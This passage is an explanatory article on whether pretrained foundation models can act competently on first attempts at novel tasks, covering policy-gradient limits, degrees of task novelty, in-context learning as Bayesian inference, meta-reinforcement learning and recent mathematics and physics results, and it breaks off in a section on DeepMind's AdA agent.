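# Whether pretrained foundation models can act competently on first attempts at novel tasks

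## First attempts, and why trial and error cannot train an act that happens once

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use for many different tasks. The language models behind chat assistants and coding tools are familiar examples. People routinely give these models tasks that nobody prepared them for, so it matters how well a model does on its first attempt. A poor first attempt often does little harm, because the user can try again. But a few actions, such as making a surgical cut or ordering a power line shut down, allow no second try.

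### Models, agents and harnesses

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does with its input.

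Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, with no reward for completing a task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system acts, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Task-specific reinforcement here means reinforcement learning on the same task that the system will later face, or close variants of it. Zero-shot performance is how a model performs a task from instructions alone, with no worked examples and no further training.

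A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. An agent takes a series of actions through tools or controls and receives their results. The software that makes this possible is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as determining what the model receives, which tools it may call, where its memory is stored and when a run ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding", while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves that word for the instructions and tool descriptions around a model. The distinction between model and harness matters for first attempts because a harness can let an agent check its work or retry a failed step, so the same model may fail with a poorer harness.

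### What "first attempt" can mean

A student pilot's first solo landing contains a first action, when the pilot raises the nose a few metres above the runway, using only what they already know about that movement. The landing is also part of a full run at the task, the whole approach, during which the pilot watches the airspeed and corrects a drift to the left. If the approach looks bad, the pilot can climb away and try again (a go-around). The landing is also a first real use, because the pilot has landed many times before but always with an instructor aboard.

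Under US rules, the solo is a first only in that last sense. *Solo requirements for student pilots*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a knowledge test on the airspace around the airport and the flight characteristics of the make and model of aircraft. For a single-engine airplane, the student must also log training in fifteen groups of manoeuvres, including crosswind landings, go-arounds and approaches with a simulated engine malfunction. An instructor who gave the training within the previous 90 days must then endorse the student's logbook.

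A good solo landing is therefore weak evidence about what a novice would do at the controls. Likewise, a robot may work on its first day in a customer's kitchen after a million runs in simulated kitchens. That success at first real use doesn't show how it would have done on its first simulated run. The term "first attempt" is clearest when it means the first full run at a task, which may include many actions and some learning along the way. A one-shot action is one that can't be undone or tried again, and a first attempt may contain several of these or none. The student's approach, for example, is reversible for minutes, until the plane is close to the ground.

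### Why reinforcement needs repetition

Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models uses policy gradients. A policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils the method down to a product of two things: a score for how good an action turned out to be, and the direction in which the weights must move to make that action likelier. Written out:

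$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $J$ the average reward, $\tau$ one complete run, $p_\theta$ the probability distribution over runs, $R(\tau)$ the run's reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient of $J$ is the average, over runs, of the run's reward times the gradient of the log-probability of its actions.

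The laws of flight affect which runs occur, but they do not depend on the weights, so the terms that describe them drop out of the derivation and do not appear in the bracket. A trainer therefore needs no theory of aerodynamics to improve a landing, but all information about consequences has to come from the runs.

The exact average covers every run that the model could produce, including very rare ones. Nobody can compute it, so trainers sample. For $N$ tries, the standard estimate, REINFORCE, is, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out,

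$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,S_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of try $i$ and $S_i$ is the direction that would make try $i$ likelier. Suppose that a simulator runs 16 landings, with a reward of 1 for a safe touchdown and 0 for anything else. If four are safe, the estimate is the sum of four directions divided by 16, and the other twelve tries add zero. If none is safe, the whole sum is zero and the weights stay where they were. For a model that lands safely once in a thousand tries, about 98 in every 100 such batches would be empty in this way.

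Trainers often subtract the batch's average reward, so that failures also push the policy away from what it did. But when every try fails, every reward equals the average and the terms are again zero. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) calls such a problem a "cliff". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives rare successes more weight by dividing by the number of successes instead of the number of tries, but its method still makes no update for a task with no successes. Partial credit helps more. A trainer can reward a landing for staying near the centreline even if it ends badly, so the policy can improve gradually, but the trainer can still only score what happened in a run.

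The same arithmetic applies to penalties. If no training run ends in a crash, nothing in the estimate makes crashing less likely. *Trial without Error* (2017) pointed out that the reinforcement learners of its day avoided catastrophic actions only after trying them, and sometimes not even then. In one agent that had already mastered the video game Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten as training went on, apparently because the network was forgetting what it had learned.

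An irreversible outcome also ends the series of trials. A crash provides one result to learn from, but it destroys the aircraft that would have used it. If the maker has a fleet, the other aircraft can benefit, which is roughly how accident investigation serves aviation. When an act will happen only once in the world, no later attempt can benefit from the result.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. They use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong without that assumption. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Testing an action may lock in the low reward, while ignoring it may mean missing the high one, so no algorithm can guarantee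 a good result.

The literature that Plaut and colleagues review avoids the problem in three ways: it assumes that errors are recoverable, gives the learner prior knowledge, or lets it ask for help. Flight training uses all three. Student pilots can abort a landing and try again, practice simulated failures, study for a knowledge test, and ask the instructor in the next seat. Prior knowledge is the most interesting of the three for foundation models, because Plaut and colleagues assume a learner that starts with none, whereas a pretrained model may have been trained on thousands of accident reports.

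The policy-gradient argument shows that reinforcement on an act cannot train that act if it never occurs in training, but not that the model will do the act badly. The same weights produce a model's behaviour on every task, so an update from one kind of landing changes how the model handles others. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* describes this as the only way standard training makes progress on its cliffs, with the model learning on nearby problems of middling difficulty and some of the gain spreading. Whether skill carries over to an act that was never rewarded depends largely on how far that act is from the tasks on which the model learned the skill.

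### Degrees of novelty

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes between situations that are new only to the system and those that are new to both the system and its developers. If the developers anticipated a situation, they may have built the answer in, through their choice of training data or otherwise, and the system's success is partly theirs. A novel task, in the strict sense, is one that neither had encountered. This is hard to establish for a model that has read much of the internet, and a claim of novelty means little without a statement of exactly what was new.

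A task can be novel to at least four degrees. The mildest is a new instance, such as the same aircraft and runway on a day with slightly different wind. Next is a new combination of familiar parts, such as a crosswind and an engine failure together after practice with each alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a toy example in language, where a model learns from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and is then given "jump twice and turn left". The third degree is new rules, where the goal stays the same but the environment responds differently, as when the flaps jam. The fourth is a new domain, which shares only abstract features with earlier tasks. For an airplane pilot, that might be flying a helicopter. Federal rules give helicopters their own list of manoeuvres, which shares traffic patterns and collision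 avoidance with the airplane list but adds hovering.

These steps differ in difficulty, and a step's difficulty depends on more than its name. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained a small network on Sudoku-like puzzles and controlled exactly what was new in each test. Every puzzle was a six-by-six grid in which each row and column had to contain each symbol once, with two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One version of the network received no information about the extra rules, another received a symbolic description of them, and a third received two solved examples. The scores are the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct.

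| What was new | No rule information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle only | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, each pair of its components seen together before | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule, some pair of its components never seen together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

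The training sets differ between some rows, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. New combinations barely lowered accuracy as long as the network had seen the individual rules side by side somewhere in training. When it had not, accuracy fell, and in the bottom row a correct description gave a lower score than no description. Gangloff and Hůla's explanation is that the network had come to rely on descriptions and had never needed to infer rules from the grid. Hiding the description in half of the training samples raised that score from 34.6 to 58.8, which is consistent with their explanation. The network has about a million weights and no pretraining on broad data, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large language model. The results are still a reason to be careful about calling a task "familiar", since practice with crosswinds and practice with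 engine failures may not amount to practice with both at once.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how large models handle changed rules. It took tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer and altered the environment, but not the instructions or the grading. In one example, the folder where an agent would normally save its result becomes read-only. The agent gets no warning. All seven models did worse on all three task sets. On one set, their average success rate on a single try fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and that of the strongest, GPT-5.5, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

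The size of these drops is partly due to the method. Singh and colleagues kept only alterations that broke a known solution, so the figures don't describe the average change an agent would meet at work. They also used GPT-5.5 to build the variants and kept only those it could solve at least once, which probably inflates its results relative to the other models'. Still, most of the models solved a good share of the altered tasks on the first try, though all did worse than on the originals.

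### Three views

One view is that broad pretraining is enough, because a model that has learned from enough of the human record already has most of what a new task requires and can infer the rest from its input as it works. Supporters can cite GPT-3, which performed passably on many tasks without explicit training for them.

Another possibility is that models must be trained to adapt by practicing on many varied tasks, so that they become good at learning new ones quickly (meta-learning). Singh and colleagues offer some support for this, since further training in altered environments improved their agents' results on altered tasks left out of that training.

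The third view is that competence extends only as far as training and experience, so more data widens that range without producing a general ability to act outside it. Chollet similarly argues that even great skill at a given task does not prove that a machine can acquire other skills.

The disagreement comes down to four points.

1. What reinforcement adds to a pretrained model. It may create new abilities, or it may mostly make the model use abilities that pretraining had already given it.
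2. Whether a model can work out an unfamiliar environment in one sitting, with its weights unchanged.
3. How often a first attempt succeeds when the task is long and early mistakes can spoil later steps.
4. Whether that success rate is enough for actions that nobody can undo, where the bar is much higher than for work that one can repeat.

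## The view that broad pretraining is enough

People who think broad pretraining is enough argue that a task that looks new usually calls for a new combination of old skills. Someone writing a safety notice for an unfamiliar machine, for example, already knows what notices look like and how machines injure people, and only has to put the two together. On this view, a pretrained model is in a similar position, because people have written down a large share of what they know how to do, and a network that learns to predict this writing well must pick up most of the skills behind it.

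### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

In 2020, developers usually got a language model to do a task well by training it further on thousands of examples. A person often needs only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether a large enough model could manage with as little. Without training GPT-3 further, they gave it an instruction followed by no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit in its input (typically 10 to 100), and had it continue the text. In-context learning is any improvement that comes from examples or feedback in the input while the model's weights stay the same.

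GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions when given only an instruction, 68.0% when also given one example, and 71.2% when given many. The last score was higher than that of any model that had been trained on the task and also answered without consulting texts. Brown and colleagues also devised tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, such as using a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once, and GPT-3 showed some skill at these.

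They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and compared all eight on 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, while accuracy with many examples rose faster, so the larger models gained more from the same examples. Even the largest, GPT-3, struggled to judge whether one statement followed from another and did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests.

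These results could mean that the model learns a new task from the examples, or that it uses them to recognise a task it met in training. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to cover both explanations and left the question open. The difference matters a lot for novel tasks, because a model that can only recognise tasks will not have met a novel one in training.

### Why prediction might produce general skills

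In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) gave a reason to expect real learning from a model that only predicts text. Early in training, a network mostly memorises, because memorising is quick to learn. For example, it can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would need, so at first it stores sums. But the internet contains far more sums than that, in price lists, exam papers and match reports. A network that tried to store them all would run out of room, and after enough examples the most compact way to predict the answers is to add.

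Branwen applied the same reasoning to learning new tasks. Text also contains countless small tasks, each slightly different from the last, and a network can't store a separate routine for every one. It predicts best if it learns a general routine for picking up a task from its context. Nobody designed GPT-3 to have such a routine, so Branwen took its in-context learning as a sign that enough varied data produces one anyway, much as some game-playing agents cope with new levels only after training on thousands of others.

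The scaling hypothesis, the general form of this claim, holds that simple networks with simple learning methods become more intelligent as they grow and train on more varied data, and that nothing else is needed. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* objected that the usual case for the hypothesis relied entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. The objection was fair, since the trend then had only one step. Two years after GPT-3, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis had held up. Models have improved a great deal since then.

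However, later models also had much more reinforcement learning, so their progress is weaker evidence for pretraining alone than GPT-3's was. Proponents now allow for this by arguing that pretraining supplies the skills and later training mostly gets the model to use them.

### Inferring the task from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put in-context learning in mathematical form. Most documents stay consistent over a long stretch. A recipe goes on being a recipe, so a model that has worked out what kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. A prompt full of worked examples is, to the model, one more document, and the model infers the concept that the examples share. Its prediction is then an average over possible concepts:

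$$p(y\mid \text{prompt})=\int p(y\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid \text{prompt})\,dc$$

Here $y$ is a possible output and $c$ a possible concept. The first factor is how likely the output would be if $c$ were the right concept, and the second is how probable $c$ is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to the prior probability of $c$, before any examples are seen, times how likely the examples would be if $c$ were right. The prior comes from pretraining, so concepts that were common in the training text start with a higher probability. As examples accumulate, one concept dominates the average, and the model behaves as though it had learned the task, although its weights have not changed.

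Xie and colleagues tested this on artificial text that they generated from known concepts. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, both learned in context. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of real models. Changing the order of the examples changed the results, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving a few.

A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a prompt pairs countries with digits: France 6, Chad 4, Bolivia 7. Perhaps the digit counts the letters in the name, or perhaps the digits are arbitrary. Under the letter rule each digit is certain. If the digits are arbitrary, each had one chance in ten of coming up. Every pair is therefore ten times likelier under the rule, and after $n$ pairs

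$$\frac{P(\text{rule}\mid n\text{ pairs})}{P(\text{arbitrary}\mid n\text{ pairs})}=\frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{arbitrary})}\times 10^{\,n}$$

If the rule has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, one pair raises the probability to about 9%, two pairs to about 50% and three to about 91%. If the prior were one in a billion, because almost nothing in the training text resembled the rule, three pairs would raise the probability only to one in a million. Nine pairs would bring it to about 50%, and ten to about 91%.

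In this account, a novel task is one whose rule has a low prior. The case for broad pretraining is strong because a few examples can make up for a low prior. A rule that is a thousand times rarer needs only three more examples. If two unrelated rules each have a prior of 1%, each needs two examples to reach even odds, and their combination, with a prior of about one in 10,000, needs four. An instruction can be even stronger evidence, since a sentence that states the letter rule outright might favour it by a factor of millions.

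By the same arithmetic, the model needs many more examples when each one is weak evidence. If each were only 10% likelier under the right rule, a rule with a prior of one in a billion would need 218 of them. A rule with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples there are. An agent whose first action can't be undone may have to take it before seeing any examples.

### How varied pretraining has to be

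Pretraining determines whether an unfamiliar rule gets any prior probability at all, and Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied pretraining directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden formula that computed a weighted sum of eight numbers, with some random noise added. A transformer received pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. The main comparison varied the number of formulas in pretraining but kept the total amount of training fixed at 500,000 batches of 256 sequences, so fewer formulas meant more practice on each.

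Raventós and colleagues compared the network with two statistical methods. One allows only the formulas used in pretraining, and the other, ridge regression, allows any formula. With up to about 64 formulas in pretraining, the network closely tracked the first method. It did as well as possible on the formulas it was trained on but could not solve new ones. With enough formulas, it could also solve new ones. In a smaller version of the network, this change came at about 2,900 formulas, and beyond that point the network learned much as it would have with an unlimited supply. Training it four times as long made little difference.

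This is good evidence for breadth, since the network became able to handle new tasks through more variety rather than more practice. But it fits poorly with a simple Bayesian account, because a learner whose prior exactly matched a pretraining set of 5,000 formulas would give every other formula a probability of zero. The network solved new formulas because it didn't behave like that learner.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a way to reconcile the two. They modelled training as a competition between two Bayesian predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises, judged on both accuracy and simplicity. A list of formulas is compact and accurate when there are few of them, but when there are thousands, the general method is simpler and nearly as accurate. This is close to Branwen's argument about stored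 sums.

However, the new formulas were still weighted sums of eight numbers, so they were new instances of a familiar kind of task rather than new rules or a new domain. The experiment therefore can't show how much variety a model would need to handle a different kind of task.

The evidence on the Bayesian account is mixed for larger models. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes experiments in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on classes of function absent from pretraining. But when the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's forecast should not change, on average, after the learner adds its own predictions to the data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work in which large language models failed this requirement. The formula is probably better as a rough guide to which tasks will be hard than as a description of what a model computes.

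### From text to action

Language models were soon producing plans for action as well as answers. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 and a related code model break household chores, such as making breakfast, into steps for a simulated character. The models were given one sample plan in the prompt and no further training. Their plans often read sensibly, but most would not run because they included actions or objects that the simulator did not have. When the researchers replaced each step with the nearest available action, the share of plans that ran rose from about 18% to about 79%, but human raters judged the converted plans somewhat less correct than the originals.

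SayCan, a Google robotics system from the same year, dealt with this by multiplying two scores. A language model rated how useful each of several hundred skills, such as picking up a sponge, would be for a person's request. A separate network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it stood. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product. In a mock kitchen, it picked a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests and carried out 74% successfully. Pretraining let the language model plan for requests it had never trained on, but the robot had learned its physical skills separately beforehand, from demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

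Both results are now dated, and they matter mainly because they showed that a model trained only to predict text could order actions sensibly on a first attempt. Today's software agents write their own programs rather than having to choose from a fixed list of skills. They run these programs, read the error messages and write better ones, which gives them many chances to correct a first attempt before it ends.

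### Problems that nobody had solved

A model may score well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training text. Testing it on unsolved problems makes this much less likely. In February 2026, OpenAI used its models to attempt the ten research-level mathematics problems in a challenge called First Proof, with some manual back-and-forth between its staff and the models. In *First Proof submissions*, the company judged at least five of its proofs to be probably correct. It had initially believed a sixth was correct too, but changed its mind after mathematicians discussed the problem.

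A far larger release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers with a broad range of results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The papers fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

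The model had little guidance. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, whereas 10,000 agents had worked on OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Three hours is long enough for an agent to try an approach, abandon it and try another, so these were first attempts in the sense of a first full run, during which the agent had plenty of room to learn.

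OpenAI did not use the standard procedure to obtain one of the model's best-known results, so that result is poor evidence of what a single prompt can do. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A computer has checked the proof, which was a step toward the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time.

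The proof does bear on the idea of recombination. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Scientific American wrote that another AI proof combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the October release, said more broadly that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory from scratch would be a significant further step.

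The pretraining view predicts this, though sceptics may see it as a limit. If new results come from combining old skills in new ways, a model that knows most of the literature should find combinations that specialists have missed, and it evidently does. The view is less informative about problems that would require a concept nobody has written about.

### Unpublished physics

Open problems are a hard test, but a model's successes on them reveal little about its reliability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability more directly, using 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring fields considerably longer. Many contributors adapted a problem from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer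 from the old one.

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents, both with and without web search. Each agent had one attempt at every problem, without hints, and could write and run programs.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search, of 50 | Solved without, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
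| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers with web search cost about $2.30 each. Several first looked wrong, but in each case the specialists then found a subtle error in their own solution. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find the differential equation that would produce a given curve.

The agents did almost as well without the web as with it, and for the pretraining view this comparison between the two columns is as interesting as the top score. Some of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, which a person would have needed to look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which is the sort of knowledge that broad pretraining should provide.

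Having the right paper was not always enough, though. One problem required a calculation in a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper contained a similar one in five dimensions. With web access, the agents running Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The stronger agents adapted them to four dimensions, so models clearly differ in how well they recombine what they find.

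The problems in this test are also novel only in a limited way. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. In the terms used earlier, most are new instances or new combinations, and few would count as new rules. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a little leakage is possible.

The test scored only final answers, and *PHYRD* (2026) points out that in theoretical physics a matching number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. The PHYRD benchmark includes 43 problems whose theoretical conditions differ from those in the source paper. The remaining failures there involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are not good at noticing when a problem is too hard as posed and switching to a simpler,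 equally interesting one.

### Reinforcement and cheap failures

An obvious objection is that today's leading models have had further training after pretraining. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google says it trained its 2025 mathematical olympiad model with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and problem-solving data. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Such a model's success could be due as much to reinforcement learning as to pretraining.

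The objection is weaker than it first appears when applied to unsolved problems. A computer can score attempted proofs of an open problem, but training has nothing to reinforce while every attempt fails, so practice on the problem itself is unlikely to explain a solution. Training aimed at mathematics may not be necessary either. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model that settled the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane, was general-purpose. OpenAI had neither trained it specifically for mathematics nor aimed it at that problem.

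Practice on other proofs could well have taught a model to check a lemma before relying on it, or to give up on an approach that isn't working, and these habits would help with an open problem too. Outsiders can't tell how much of this practice the model behind the October results had, because the model is closed. Mathematicians have objected to this, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes, though mainly because they want to understand and build on the results. Measuring how much pretraining and reinforcement each contributed takes experiments that separate the two stages, and neither the mathematics nor the physics results come from such experiments.

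A second objection is that failures in mathematics do almost no harm. OpenAI published nothing on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and those runs used up only computing time. A system that fails nine times in ten is extremely useful for open problems, because a correct proof is permanent and nobody has to act on the failures, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for landing an aircraft. A few of the published proofs also contained errors. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics.

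The physics test is better evidence of reliability, because every problem counted and each agent had a single run. But 49 successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, even if one treats the problems as a random sample of such work. The 98% is also a success rate for first submissions, which the agents could revise before anyone saw them. They had up to eight hours for most problems, during which they could rerun a script or correct a sign error.

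## The view that models must be trained to adapt

Some researchers think models must learn to adapt by training on other tasks where they have to explore, notice their mistakes and correct them. A model trained this way should become competent during its first attempt at a new task, though not from its first action. Someone who rents a different car every week has had similar preparation. They will often switch on the wipers when they mean to signal, but they are practised at getting used to cars, so within a few minutes they have found the right lever and learned how sharply the car brakes.

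People who hold this view accept that pretraining supplies knowledge, but they doubt that knowledge is enough. Someone who knows a lot about cars still has to find out which lever works the wipers in an unfamiliar one. Finding such things out is a skill, and an agent's training may not have given it that skill.

### How a network learns to learn

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, pointed out that the best reinforcement learners needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari video game, while a person had needed two hours. They blamed the learners' lack of prior knowledge. Instead of designing a faster learning algorithm by hand, they trained a network to become one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called the approach deep meta-reinforcement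 learning. It works like this:

1. A program draws a task at random from a large family, such as a maze with a new layout and a new target.
2. The network attempts the task several times. Besides its view of the maze, it receives its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal when an attempt ends.
3. The maze resets after each attempt but the network's memory does not, so whatever it noticed in the first attempt is available in the second. The memory resets only when the program draws a new task.
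4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole series of attempts.

In symbols, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t} r_{k,t}\Big],\qquad a_{k,t}\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_{k,t})$$

where $M$ is a task from the family $\rho$, $n$ is the number of attempts, $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $k$, and $h_{k,t}$ is everything the network has seen so far in the series. (Duan and colleagues also give later rewards somewhat less weight.) The policy-gradient formula still applies, except that a "run" now means the whole series and each action depends on the history as well as the current situation.

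Training favours exploration without an explicit instruction to explore, because the total reward counts both attempts and a network that maps the maze in its first attempt can go straight to the target in its second. After training, the weights stay fixed. On a new task, all the learning happens in the network's activity, the numbers it carries forward from one step to the next.

### Two slot machines

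The simplest test of this method is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines. In one of Wang and colleagues' versions, one machine pays out on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, with the better machine chosen at random at the start of each series of pulls.

Without memory, no setting of the weights can average more than 5 wins, because each machine is equally likely to be the good one. With memory, the first result is already worth a lot. If the agent pulls the left machine and wins, that win was nine times likelier from the good machine than from the bad one, so the left machine is now the good one with probability 90%. Pulling it again wins with probability

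$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

By the same arithmetic, the other machine is more likely to be the good one after a loss. A network that has learned only to stay after a win and switch after a loss will average $0.5+9\times0.82$, or about 7.9 wins. One that keeps a running tally of the evidence will average about 8.4, and someone who knew the good machine from the start would average 9. Each improvement in the strategy earns more reward, so training can reinforce it. The trained network stores the strategy in its weights, while the tally for the current pair of machines exists only in its activations.

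With the tally, the chance of a win is 82% on the second pull, 88% on the fourth and almost 90% on the tenth. On the first pull it is 50%, and training cannot raise it.

Real networks came close to the ideal. With ten machines and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network averaged 83.5 wins, against 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical hand-designed method. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind, averaging 438.9 wins to the Gittins index's 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method, so it had enough memory, and its performance had been limited by the reinforcement learning used to train it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that, in general, the learned strategy approximates the best possible Bayesian one if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best weights.

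### Paying for information

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows why a well-trained explorer may make a poor first move on purpose. The agent had five pulls to spread across eleven machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, but the agent could not know in advance which one paid 5. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its exact payout identified the machine that paid 5.

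A first pull on an ordinary machine yields 1.4 on average, while a first pull on the eleventh yields only 0.55. But starting with the eleventh makes it possible to earn 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary machines one by one, and staying with the good one if it is found, yields an average total of 11. The trained network used the eleventh machine first and then went straight to the good one.

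Pulling the eleventh machine first is right only because four pulls follow. In a game with a single pull, the best choice is any ordinary machine, but an agent trained only on the five-pull game would presumably still pull the eleventh. Training to adapt can therefore make a system worse at tasks that allow only one action.

Wang and colleagues also adapted a classic experiment with monkeys. In the test, the network saw two pictures that had never appeared in training. Choosing one earned a point, and choosing the other lost one. The network chose up to ten times as the pictures swapped sides at random. Its first choice was a guess, but after that it picked the right picture every time. However, even with the best settings and the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

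### AdA, an agent trained on billions of small worlds

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the largest test of whether the method could work on a broader family of tasks than slot machines or mazes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) had introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which a task combines a game, a landscape and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent).

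The extension added rules that work like toy chemistry. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover them by moving objects around. Some rules are dead ends that use up an object the agent needs, which may make the task impossible until the world resets. By varying the goals, objects and rules, the system can generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and the agent earns reward only while the goal is met.

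DeepMind trained AdA much as in RL², giving it one to six attempts at each task and a memory that lasted across attempts. They made two changes to get the method to work at this scale.

- **The curriculum.** Most tasks drawn at random were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team tried two ways of selecting tasks at the edge of its ability. One compared its scores with those of a policy that did nothing. The other kept the tasks where the agent's predictions of its own reward were furthest off in the last attempt. Both worked far better than random selection.
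- **The memory.** A standard recurrent network, the type that Duan and colleagues used, did not adapt in these worlds. AdA used a transformer that could look back over about 1,800 time steps, or six attempts of the longest kind.

The single-player version had 353 million parameters, drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks and took about five weeks to train on 64 specialised chips.

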